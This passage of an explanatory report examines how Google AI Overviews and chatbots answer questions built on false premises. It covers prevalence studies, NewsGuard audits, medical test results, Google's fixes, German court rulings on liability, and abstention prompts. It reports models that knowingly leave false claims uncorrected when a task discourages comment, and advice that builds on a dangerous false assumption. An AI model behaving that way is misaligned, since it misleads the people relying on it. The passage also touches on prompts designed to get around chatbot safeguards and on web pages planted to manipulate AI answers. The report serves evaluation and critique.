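| Natural Questions, a published set of real Google queries | Under 5% | Heavily filtered before publication |
| Explain Like I'm Five, in a separate study | 10% | Left out questions whose premise was only partly wrong |
| Chatbot conversations | About 13% | Only 100 questions |
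| Explain Like I'm Five, in *CREPE* | About 25% | Popular questions from a forum for confusing subjects |

The lowest figure comes from the most relevant source, questions that people typed into Google. But Yu and colleagues think the rate is low because of the filtering, which may have removed many of the questions that had no good answer. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, the source of the 13% figure, also cites a rate of 21% from a 2021 study. According to Yu and colleagues, that study also used Natural Questions, but looked for assumptions that a given text could not verify. This category is broader because it can include true assumptions that the text doesn't mention.

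Some of the variation is unavoidable because people disagree about what a question assumes. Yu and colleagues asked people to judge questions by searching the web, without seeing the popular reply. Nearly half of the participants' errors were on questions that were ambiguous or where it was debatable whether the premise needed correcting.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measures how often models accept a premise, using queries about health, science and general knowledge that express assumptions with varying strength. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. They were 2% to 11% more accurate than models that don't, but were still more likely to accept an assumption when the user stated it more strongly.

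As a rough estimate from these figures, a million Google searches phrased as questions would produce about 8,400 bad answers if 5% had a false premise, overviews appeared for 64.7% of those, and 26% of the overviews failed to challenge the premise. The total would be about 68,000 if 25% had a false premise and 42% of the overviews failed to challenge it. Even if Google's filters removed nine in ten of the overviews on false-premise questions, the lower estimate would be about 840.

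The calculation combines results from different questions and systems, so it can't show how many bad answers Google gives. It does show that the problem is negligible only if false premises are much rarer in Google searches than in any of these collections, or if Google prevents nearly all the bad answers. Both are possible, but Google has not published the data needed to establish either.

### Jokes and sincere mistakes

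A wrong answer about an invented saying is unlikely to mislead the person who invented it. The risk is greater when people believe the premise and may act on the answer, especially in searches about health or a rumour in the news. Tests on these subjects are therefore more relevant to harm than further tests on invented sayings.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to Euronews (2025), it gives each chatbot three prompts about each of 10 claims. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Only the second is clearly a false-premise question, so the combined results don't measure how often chatbots accept false premises.

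NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to chatbots adopting web search, which made them answer more often but exposed them to unreliable pages.

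The share of responses that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, an improvement not reflected in the headline. Among responses that gave an answer, the share repeating a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the headline implies. Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how much better it is to decline than to repeat a falsehood. Declining is safer for someone who already believes the claim, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

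The case against web search is also weaker than it looks, because NewsGuard did not test the same chatbots on the same claims with search on and off. Perplexity went from repeating no false claims in August 2024 to repeating 46% a year later, according to TechBriefly (2025). Gaining access to search can't explain that rise, since Perplexity was already search-based in 2024.

Results also vary a lot from month to month, perhaps because the claims change. NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 28% of responses in June 2025. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) reported 20%, and the rate rose to 35% in August. The audits are good evidence that chatbots repeat false news claims fairly often, but poor evidence of a steady trend. It is also unclear how well they apply to AI Overviews, which Google said in 2024 it aimed not to show for hard news.

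A smaller study, *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, tested AI Overviews directly with a week of searches in January 2026. Some searches were about chemtrails, the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The others were about 15-minute cities, a plan for putting services close to people's homes that some people believe is a means of controlling them. The researchers took the searches from online forums and Google Trends. Some were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others suggested that the searcher believed the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation".

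Most overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, though often by saying little more than that they were misinformation. The overviews did worse on 15-minute cities, the newer subject, where 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. This falls between accepting and correcting the premise, and it could strengthen a belief without stating it as fact. Queries worded to suggest belief also produced noticeably different overviews. Google responded that overviews are meant to match web content "to the words in your query", which is close to the critics' explanation of how a premise gets into the answer.

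Overviews may have done better on chemtrails because many pages had already debunked the claims. Google has also had longer to work on that subject, since it demoted some chemtrail results after criticism in 2015. Two subjects are too few to separate these explanations.

Health questions provide the strongest evidence that sincere mistakes can lead to dangerous answers. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians advise patients. Each was a question where the clinician had corrected a mistaken assumption instead of just answering. The researchers began with 33,090 questions, but the 3.3% they kept is not an estimate of how common false premises are, because they excluded many questions for other reasons, such as relying on a photograph, and clinicians may not have corrected every mistake.

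The study tested five models on 100 of the questions. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88 of them but gave advice that treated a false assumption as sound in 73, so it did both in at least 61. Claude Opus 4.5 addressed at least one false assumption in 78 and gave such advice in 60.

In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin wants to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She needs urgent medical care, because foot infections can be serious for people with diabetes. GPT-5's answer included a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for approaching the problem safely at home. This answer would have passed a test that required only a correction. Physicians reviewed 10 GPT-5 responses that contained corrections and found that the correction made up no more than 5% of the text in three of them.

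When given passages from medical sources, GPT-5 addressed false assumptions less often, in 75 questions instead of 88, but it also gave advice based on them slightly less often, in 67 instead of 73. Claude Opus 4.5 changed in the same way. The passages seem to have made both models less likely to answer the question as asked, but no better at explaining what was wrong with it.

*MedRedFlag* did not test AI Overviews, and its forum questions may be longer and more personal than those people type into a search box. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false presuppositions in the cancer questions. That result is even worse than *MedRedFlag*'s, but *Cancer-Myth* deliberately selected questions that models had failed to correct, so its cases are unusually difficult.

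Google removed some health overviews in January 2026, but in searches Xu and colleagues ran that spring, overviews still appeared for 26.6% of health queries, about twice the overall rate. The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in these overviews, the highest share for any subject, though the sample included only 74 health overviews. People may also be inclined to believe them. Sambara and colleagues cite a 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 63% of US adults who look for health information online considered AI-generated results somewhat or very reliable.

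## What providers changed and whether it held

A search company can deal with a false premise by withholding the AI answer, keeping bad pages out of its sources, or having the model correct the question. The changes Google described in May 2024, after the rocks and glue answers, withhold the answer or restrict its sources, and none involved telling searchers that they had assumed something untrue.

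### The changes of May 2024

Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements and described a few of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that "shouldn't show an AI Overview", which acts on triggering
- limits on satire and humour, which act on the choice of source pages
- limits on user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that "could offer misleading advice", which also act on the sources
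- triggering restrictions for queries where overviews were proving less helpful, with further restrictions for health

Google is the only source for these changes, and it gave no before-and-after figures. Outsiders have to judge the changes by later search answers.

Google's restrictions on which searches trigger an AI Overview may have had the largest effect. Roytburg reports an estimate by BrightEdge, a content marketing platform, that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, saying BrightEdge had probably looked at a narrow set of queries that did not represent Search traffic. Both could be right if BrightEdge's queries lost most of their overviews while Search as a whole lost far fewer. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of trending searches in 2026, but they used different queries, so their figure doesn't confirm the fall.

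A drop from 84% to 15% would remove about 82% of overviews. If false-premise questions lost overviews at the same rate as other searches, the number of bad answers would also fall by about 82%, even if the remaining overviews accepted false premises as often as before. Fewer social media posts about bad answers that summer would therefore have been poor evidence that the system had become better at spotting false premises.

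Two re-tests of the glue answer in June 2024 gave different results. According to Roytburg, The Verge found that asking Google how much glue to add to pizza still produced the original advice, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Fortune's reporters tried various searches for pizza, cheese and glue and got no overview. The wording may explain the difference. The Verge's question assumes that glue belongs on a pizza, whereas the original search, as Germain recalled it, asked about sliding cheese and assumed nothing false.

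The Verge's result also shows a weakness in restricting sources. Google may well have stopped using the forum joke, but by then journalists had written about it, and their articles contained the same words. Fortune's result looks more like a triggering restriction, and Roytburg thought Google might have noticed the problem and adjusted the system. That would stop people from seeing the glue advice, but it wouldn't make the system better at handling similar questions.

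Google's limits on satire are hard to assess because the company did not explain how its systems identify it. In April 2025 an overview apparently repeated Ben Black's April Fools' story about roundabouts in Cwmbran. A driving website had also carried the story, and a filter that relied on labels or a list of satirical sites could have missed it there.

Google's limit on user-generated content covers only answers that could give misleading advice. The December 2024 overview about *Encanto 2* relied on a wiki page written by fans, and in June 2026 overviews presented SCP stories written by volunteers as fact. Neither a film's release date nor a description of a walking head is advice, so the limit could have worked as Google described and still allowed both errors.

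### Invented idioms eleven months later

In April 2025, many people who searched for the meanings of sayings they had just made up got a confident explanation, despite Google's new detection of nonsensical queries. In its reply to Android Authority, Google called these searches "nonsensical", the same word it had used eleven months earlier when describing the improved detection.

"You can't lick a badger twice" may have been a harder test than it looks. Anyone who knows what rocks are can see that a question about eating them is odd, but this phrase has the form of a proverb, and many real proverbs sound just as strange to someone who hasn't heard them. To tell invented proverbs from real ones, a filter would probably need more than the wording, such as a lack of exact matches for the phrase.

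Google's aim also seems to have changed. In 2024 the company wrote of nonsensical queries that shouldn't show an overview. In 2025 it defended showing one for such queries, saying it could provide "helpful context". These positions may be compatible, because the earlier wording could mean that only some nonsensical queries should go without an overview. But if Google had come to see the idiom explanations as helpful, better detection would not have removed them, because the system could have classified the badger query as nonsense and answered it anyway.

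The reply explained why the overviews appeared but did not promise a fix. PC Gamer's later tests still produced explanations for some invented phrases, so any fix made by then was at most partial.

Fixes of this kind are hard to confirm. In a trademark case about Google's AI answers, the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) noted that the system writes a new text for every query, so the answers are not reliably repeatable. A convincing re-test would require entering the April 2025 phrases many times on a known date, along with new phrases of the same form in case Google had blocked only the old ones.

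Google has also replaced the model that writes the overviews. A newer model could help more than any filter, because it might recognise a false premise and correct it while writing. Oumi tested the change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but its questions had sound premises, so the results don't show whether the newer model corrects false ones. But the SCP overviews appeared after that change, so the newer model did not stop the feature from presenting fiction as fact.

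### Health answers

Google's 2024 list included extra restrictions on when health searches trigger overviews. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, analyzed 146 million results pages and found an overview for 44.1% of medical queries, more than double the rate for all queries in its data, according to Search Engine Journal. The share might have been even higher without the restrictions, but they clearly did not make health overviews rare.

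The article summarises an investigation in which The Guardian ran health searches and showed the overviews to charities and medical experts. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said that advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" for people with that cancer and could leave them too unwell for treatment. Athena Lamnisos, who runs the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, objected to an overview that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could assess, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

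In January 2026 Google removed some health overviews. Once someone has noticed a bad answer, this kind of removal stops the overview from appearing for that search. It prevents further harm from that answer, which matters a great deal when the advice concerns cancer treatment, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks a pap test checks for vaginal cancer would no longer see that belief falsely confirmed, but they would have to find the correction among the links.

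Xu and colleagues still found overviews on about a quarter of health searches that spring, so Google had not withdrawn them from health as a whole. That share is well below the Ahrefs figure, but the two analyses used different queries, so the gap does not measure how much Google removed. The Guardian found that repeating a search could produce a different summary drawn from different sources, so a single search can't show that a particular answer no longer appears.

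### A rule for publishers

In May 2026 Google changed its spam policies, the rules for websites that appear in Search. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints both versions. The old definition of spam covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Search "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI responses. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported the change on 15 May and quoted Google as saying it wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search.

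Google therefore presented the new wording as a clarification. If the policies had always applied to AI answers, they already covered attempts like Germain's hot-dog article in February, whose claim Google's overviews repeated. In that case, the change gave Google no new powers, though it could still deter people from trying to manipulate AI answers. Schwartz observes that a lot of advice circulates on how to get cited in AI answers and that some of it may break the rules. Neither report includes evidence that manipulation became less common afterwards.

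The policy lets Google take action against source sites that break it. It suits cases of deliberate deception, such as a company publishing fake rankings of its own products. It is a poor fit for satire and fiction, whose writers were not trying to manipulate Search. The man who allegedly posed as a 49ers player may not have been trying to either.

The policy doesn't address invented idioms, because no web page is at fault. No publisher had claimed that "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" was a saying. The premise came from Willison's query, and the claim that the phrase had an established meaning first appeared in the overview. The pages about black swans beside it broke no rule. If Google had removed them, the search would have returned the next-closest matches, and the model could have written the same explanation. A check would have to examine the query or the answer to catch the mistake,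 since it appeared nowhere else.

### Other providers

A company's search product may not challenge false assumptions even if the company's specification says its model should and the model does well on a test of this. The specification states an aim, and a test without search measures what the model does with its own knowledge, leaving out the pages the product retrieves. For example, Sambara and colleagues put their medical questions to GPT-5, not to ChatGPT's web search.

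After publicity about the mistakes, ChatGPT corrected its answer about the hot-dog contest and Bing Chat corrected its answer about the Bard shutdown. By then the web contained articles about both mistakes, so the corrections don't show that OpenAI or Microsoft changed how its product handles false premises in general.

By August 2025, the leading chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped declining to answer its prompts about false news claims. Their providers had apparently moved away from abstention, although nobody presented this as a fix. The change came after Google had promised more abstention for nonsensical queries.

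These observations all come from outside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity may have set goals or run tests that the observations do not reflect.

### German rulings on liability

German courts have considered what Google must do when someone complains about a false AI answer. Their rulings concerned false or disputed claims about companies, people and products, not false-premise questions as such. But the case behind the most detailed ruling, from Munich, began with a query that contained an accusation.

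In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publisher and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised people on what to do. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that the overview had linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

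Google's autocomplete offered "Betrugsmasche" after the publisher's name, which Google did not dispute in court. A person with no suspicions could therefore have picked up the accusation from Google's suggestion and then seen it confirmed in Google's overview. Google's defence that misleading searches are unrealistic is hard to apply to a search its own autocomplete suggested.

The case also includes a dated series of searches on the same subject, which is rare. The accusation appeared on 20 January and, in different words, on 26 January. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later overviews corrected the accusation, warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

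Google said the new text came from a machine-learning revision and argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, and the judges did not think anyone could reliably rule out a recurrence with the algorithms in use. The same caution is reasonable for any fix to a system that generates each answer anew.

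#### Whether users can check the links

Google argued at the hearing that users could check an overview by following its links, and that they generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. LG München I accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not normally release Google from liability for the statement. Newspaper publishers can similarly already be liable under German press law for a front-page headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even though readers could turn to the article inside.

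The judges considered the overview a complete statement too. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to distrust every overview and read all the linked pages.

In this case, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies, so a careful reader could have learned from them that the claim lacked support, but not that it was false. Google's efforts to place more links near the text they support make this kind of checking easier, but readers still have to do it themselves.

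The court thought Google could do some of the checking itself, at least by comparing an overview with its source pages. That comparison would have caught the invented connection between the companies, but not the advice to eat rocks, which was on the linked page.

The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained both by email and through Google's online form. German courts had limited the duty to obvious violations for ordinary search results, but the judges refused to do the same for overviews. A person harmed by a claim that appears only in the overview cannot sue the linked sites, because they never made it. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, that person might have no remedy against anyone.

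The court granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected the publishers' request about an alleged link to a debt collection agency. According to PPC Land, the judges did not consider that claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false.

Google responded that overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" and that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The first claim fits this case poorly, because the court had found statements in the overview that none of its sources made. Foo reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) that Google then announced an appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow". But the parties settled out of court, according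 to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, which cites The Decoder. The appeal therefore never produced a ruling on the Munich court's reasoning.

#### What other German courts decided

In September 2025 a Frankfurt court considered an application by plastic surgeons who objected to an overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges dismissed it because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, although they thought a false overview could be unlawful under competition law. Later that month a Hamburg court prohibited an overview that described harsh customer criticism of a company without any factual basis. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court did not hold Google liable for every error, but required it to act once the affected company had shown that the claim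 was untrue. Google had ignored the company's request before the case.

The Berlin court (LG Berlin II) reached a different result on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. It rejected an application from a perfume company that objected to Google's AI answers naming its brands when people asked for cheaper imitations. The court reasoned that Google neither steers the content of the answers nor gives the impression that they are its own commercial communication. The Munich judges, by contrast, had emphasised that Google alone controls the algorithms.

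The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* says the Berlin decision reached the opposite conclusion, though in a different context. The Berlin judges had to decide whether Google had used a trademark as EU law defines use, which depends on whether a company uses the sign in its own commercial communication. A court could accept their answer and still hold Google responsible for a false accusation in the same overview.

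A court in Aachen later followed the Munich court in a case about AI Mode. According to Xataka, a colleague told a former chief physician about the AI answer that appeared when someone searched for his name with a word about being released from his duties. According to the answer, he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual assault and left with a six-figure payment. The events apparently involved another former manager at the same hospital, and the linked news articles did not name the doctor. Searches for his name with terms such as "court proceedings" produced similarly detailed falsehoods.

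These searches also came close to containing a premise, because adding "court proceedings" to a person's name suggests that there were some. The system found real proceedings and attached them to the wrong man. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation", in which true facts combine into a false answer. Checking each fact separately would have missed the error, because the proceedings were real.

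Google told the doctor that it had reviewed his complaint and would take no action. The Aachen court then issued its order without first hearing from Google, which could still appeal. The order shows how one court treated an urgent complaint, but it is weaker evidence of how German courts will eventually settle the issue.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno thinks the German decisions are converging on liability. He includes a May 2026 ruling from Hamm that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, but leaves out the Berlin decision, which fits the pattern less neatly. A decision from the federal court would carry far more weight than any regional one, though the Hamm case rests on unfair-competition law and may not settle questions about defamation.

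Even a strict rule on liability would cover only some false-premise failures. The publisher and the doctor each had a reputation to defend and lawyers to write to Google. An overview that invents a meaning for a saying about badgers doesn't defame anyone, and a searcher who believes it is unlikely to find out that the meaning was invented.

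## Should a search answer correct, hedge or stay silent?

The best response to a false premise depends on how sure the system can be that the premise is false, and on what the searcher might do with the answer. Finding no match for the invented saying "You can't lick a badger twice" is only moderate evidence that nobody says it, and an error either way does little harm. *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, by Yuehan Qin and five colleagues, gives the example "Is penicillin safe for treating my shellfish allergy symptoms?" The system can be surer that this premise is false, because penicillin is an antibiotic, which treats bacterial infections and does nothing for an allergic reaction. A wrong answer could also do more harm, since the searcher may be having a severe reaction, which can kill.

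A search page could respond to each question in four ways:

| Response | "You can't lick a badger twice meaning" | "Is penicillin safe for treating my shellfish allergy symptoms?" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | Links only | Links only |
| Correction | "There is no such saying." | "Penicillin does not treat allergic reactions. If you have trouble breathing or your throat is swelling, call an ambulance." |
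| Hedged interpretation | "I find no record of this saying, but it could mean that you can't fool the same person twice." | "I find no record of penicillin as an allergy treatment, but it could help if a rash becomes infected." |
| Direct answer | "It means that you can't fool the same person twice." | "Yes, penicillin is generally safe for most people." |

The direct answer about penicillin is the opening of a model's response that Qin and colleagues give as an example of an error. The other wordings are invented.

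Showing only links makes sense when a query looks odd but the system can't tell what is wrong with it. Google does this through its triggering restrictions. Someone who made up the badger line loses nothing, and someone who half remembers a real proverb can still look through the results. But searchers have to find the mistake themselves. A person with a shellfish allergy could open an accurate page about the safety of penicillin and still believe that penicillin treats allergies.

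People also seem to dislike refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 participants rate an AI system's responses to general questions. Some responses were correct, some contained deliberate errors and, in four of the five versions of the experiment, some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made refusals more satisfying when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also judged the other answers from a system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those from a system that never did.

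This gives a company that measures satisfaction a reason to keep answering, but satisfaction is a poor guide to what helps someone with an allergy. Leaving out an AI Overview is less of a refusal than saying "I'm unable to answer that question", because the page still shows links. The experiment did not test premise corrections as a separate kind of response, so people may react to them differently.

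A correction is the only one of the four responses that tells the person with the allergy what they need to know. The rest of the answer has to agree with it. GPT-5's advice on the infected toe failed to do this, because it warned against removing the splinter and then explained how to do it. A correction works less well for the badger phrase. No search can establish that a saying doesn't exist, because families and small regions have sayings that nobody has put online, so "There is no such saying" would overstate the evidence. A false correction can also lead someone to abandon a true belief, as Google's overview might have done with Yo-Yo Ma's place in the Classical Music Hall of Fame.

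The hedged interpretation is better for the saying because it reports what the search found and presents the meaning as a guess. Defending the idiom answers as interpretations requires no more than that. The same wording is harmful for the penicillin question because it makes a settled matter sound uncertain, and its second half gives the reader a reason to try the drug.

Hedging can also make people trust a system less when it is right. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task people did with an AI partner. When the partner hedged according to its own uncertainty, it did so on 29 turns where it was wrong and 13 where it was right. People accepted 49% of the correct turns with the hedge, compared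 with 87% without it. They accepted 41% of the wrong turns with the hedge and 57% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were tiny and the task was not search, but the results are a reason to hedge about something specific, such as a missing record, rather than add "this may be wrong" to every answer.

A direct answer is right for most searches, because most premises are true. Even for the badger phrase, a direct answer is wrong only in implying that people use the phrase. For the allergy question, it is the worst of the four responses, because people may well believe it and it could delay treatment. Nahar and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

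It therefore makes sense to hedge when answering the question about the saying and to correct the one about the medicine. A search system has to make that choice automatically, without anyone having labelled the query as mistaken.

### Prompts that encourage abstention

Xie and colleagues, whose main experiment found that search improved answers but slightly reduced abstention, also tested four ways of making models with search abstain more often. None of them involved retraining a model:

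- An instruction said that the question might be unanswerable and that, if so, the model should briefly explain why and respond "I don't know".
- Examples added five worked questions to that instruction, three of them unanswerable.
- Self-evaluation made the model classify each question as answerable or not before responding.
- Negative documents, the artificial pages described earlier, went into the collection that the models searched.

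The table shows the averages for six models. The abstention column covers all three kinds of unanswerable question.

| Method | Correct answers | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no extra measures | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Self-evaluation | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Negative documents | 70.9% | 53.8% |

All three changes to the prompt raised abstention by at least ten points and lowered correct answers by less than two points. The instruction and the examples also reduced the computation for each correct response by about 24% and 20%, respectively. Even with the examples, the models still answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

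The prompts were also designed to produce abstention rather than correction. In a worked example about the capital of the moon, the reasoning includes the correction that the moon has no capital, but the final answer is "I don't know". A product that copied this format and showed only the final answer would hide the useful correction.

### When more abstention is worth the cost

Whether a search company should use such a prompt depends on how many of its users' questions are unanswerable. Call that share *u*. Adding examples gains 13.2 points on the unanswerable questions and loses 1.8 points on the others, so it helps overall if

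13.2*u* > 1.8(1 − *u*)

This is true when *u* is greater than 1.8/15, or 12%. The other three methods have almost the same threshold, between 11.7% and 13.0%, because their smaller gains come with smaller losses.

The calculation so far assumes that answering an unanswerable question is exactly as bad as losing a correct answer. If it is *w* times as bad, the threshold becomes

1.8 / (1.8 + 13.2*w*)

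If each bad answer counts as much as five lost good ones (*w* = 5), the threshold falls to about 2.7%. In 1,000 searches, 50 of them unanswerable, the examples would prevent about 7 bad answers and lose about 17 good ones, which is a weighted gain of about 33 against a loss of 17.

False premises appeared in under 5% of the filtered Google queries and about 25% of questions on the Explain Like I'm Five forum. At 25%, the examples would be worth using even if accepting a false premise were no worse than losing an answer. At 5%, it would have to be at least 2.6 times as bad, and at 1%, at least 13.5 times. It seems at least 13.5 times as bad for the allergy question, but less than 2.6 times as bad for the badger phrase.

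Several assumptions could change these thresholds:

- The gain on false premises is the same as the average gain on all unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues did not report it separately for these methods.
- A provider's model behaves like the average of the six. With examples, Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost no correct answers at all, so its threshold was zero. Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.8 points and gained 16.5, which puts its threshold at about 19%.
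- The questions resemble real searches. Half of the test questions were unanswerable by design, and all came from existing test sets instead of search logs.
- "I don't know" is as good as a correction. For the allergy question it clearly isn't.

The relevant share of false-premise queries is their share among searches that reach the model. If Google's filters already remove most of these queries, those that remain may be too few to justify a more cautious prompt. But losing an answer does less harm on a results page than in a chatbot, because the searcher still has the links, so a smaller share would justify the caution.

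### Checking the premise before answering

Correcting is harder than abstaining, because the system has to identify what is wrong. Telling a model to look for false assumptions can also make it find them in sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 120 sound questions and 120 with false premises, all from Explain Like I'm Five. With ordinary instructions, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one mistaken correction, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. Some larger models also challenge sound questions, as Do and colleagues found.

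Wagner got better results by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to decide which questions should come with the instruction to challenge. Llama-3.1-8B then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. That false-alarm rate would still be too high for most search products. If 250 of 1,000 questions had false premises, the model would challenge 105 of them, along with 105 sound questions. If only 50 had false premises, it would challenge 21 of them and 133 sound questions.

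An answer can rightly challenge a false premise and still give the wrong correction. When the model had the instruction for every question, only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises matched human-written corrections in an automatic comparison. The share that were correct is probably higher, because the comparison could miss correct answers that were worded differently.

The same experiments suggest that hedging whenever a model has low confidence in its answer would not solve the problem. In five small models, confidence distinguished false premises from sound ones little better than chance. Larger models may do better, and none of the five could search for evidence.

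Qin and colleagues use retrieved evidence to check the premise before the model answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the question into a logical form. For the allergy question, this might be Treats(penicillin, shellfish allergy symptoms).
2. The system searches for related facts in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between pairs of things.
3. A model compares the logical form with those facts and judges whether the question contains a false premise.
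4. If it does, the system adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." before the model writes its answer.

Searching for the claim itself is more likely to find a contradiction than searching for an answer. For example, a system could search for whether penicillin treats allergies instead of whether penicillin is safe.

The third step is hardest when evidence is missing. Under the method's definition, a premise is false only if it conflicts with the retrieved facts, so an invented saying would pass because nothing contradicts it. In practice, the system can flag a premise without finding a contradiction. One test question asked whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The system retrieved only the fact that the film had received an award at the 81st Academy Awards, and it flagged the premise even though a film can win at both. The premise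 was false, but the same reasoning would reject any true premise that the knowledge graph left out.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many false premises a detector misses. The version that used the question's original wording had a reported accuracy of 91.11%, although it caught only 37.78% of the false premises. It accepted every true premise, so that accuracy is possible only if one premise in seven was false. With that mixture, a system that never flagged anything would score about 86%. But Qin and colleagues describe the data set as having six false versions of each true question, which is the opposite mixture. The same detector would then have an accuracy of about 47%. Ordinary searches are closer to the first mixture, because most premises are true, so a detector can score well on them while missing most of the false ones.

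The version that used logical forms throughout caught 75.56% of the false premises but wrongly rejected 20% of the true ones. In 1,000 searches with 50 false premises, it would catch 38 instead of 19, but it would also reject 190 true premises instead of none. That would be a bad trade for most searches, even if missing a false premise counted five times as much as rejecting a true one. The 20% is rough, however, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 true premises, three of which were rejected.

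The test questions were also easier to correct than many searches. They were yes-or-no questions, such as whether Hercules was in the cast of a *Lord of the Rings* film, so "No" was a sufficient correction. It wouldn't be for a question about how many eggs tigers lay. For GPT-3.5, checking the premises and passing on the result raised the share of correct answers only from 93.3% to 94.3%.

A model may also fail to correct a mistake it can recognise, if its instructions emphasise completing a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, alone and as part of a routine work request. The requests specified the output and discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they were part of a request. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and for Qwen3.5-Plus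 from 98.7% to 79.7%.

Some of the fall is unsurprising, since a model that has been asked not to comment might reasonably leave a claim uncorrected. The test was also severe. It used up to ten requests for each claim, and the published number of attempts suggests that a single uncorrected response counted as a failure. But the large differences between models suggest that training can make a model keep correcting false claims under this kind of pressure.

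Measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B suggest that the problem was not a lack of knowledge. The model assigned the false words a similarly low probability in both conditions but corrected them in only one. Chen and colleagues then shifted its internal activity towards the pattern associated with correcting, which raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2% in their test.

They did not test search products, but a model can also summarise search results without questioning the query. A provider that wants corrections should therefore make them part of the task, and test whether the model still makes them when given the product's full instructions and a page of plausible results. An answer to the allergy question would pass if it opened with a statement that penicillin is the wrong drug and contained no advice on taking it.
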